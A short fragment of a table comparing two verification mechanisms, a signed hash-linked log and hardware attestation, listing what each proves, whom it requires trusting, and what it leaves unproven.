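| Signed, hash-linked log | Who recorded the run, and that nobody changed the record after the witness received its hash | The recorder and the witness | That the entries are true and complete, and that the program is right |
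| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip reported loading the stated software | The manufacturer, and everyone with physical access | What the software did later, and whether its result is right |
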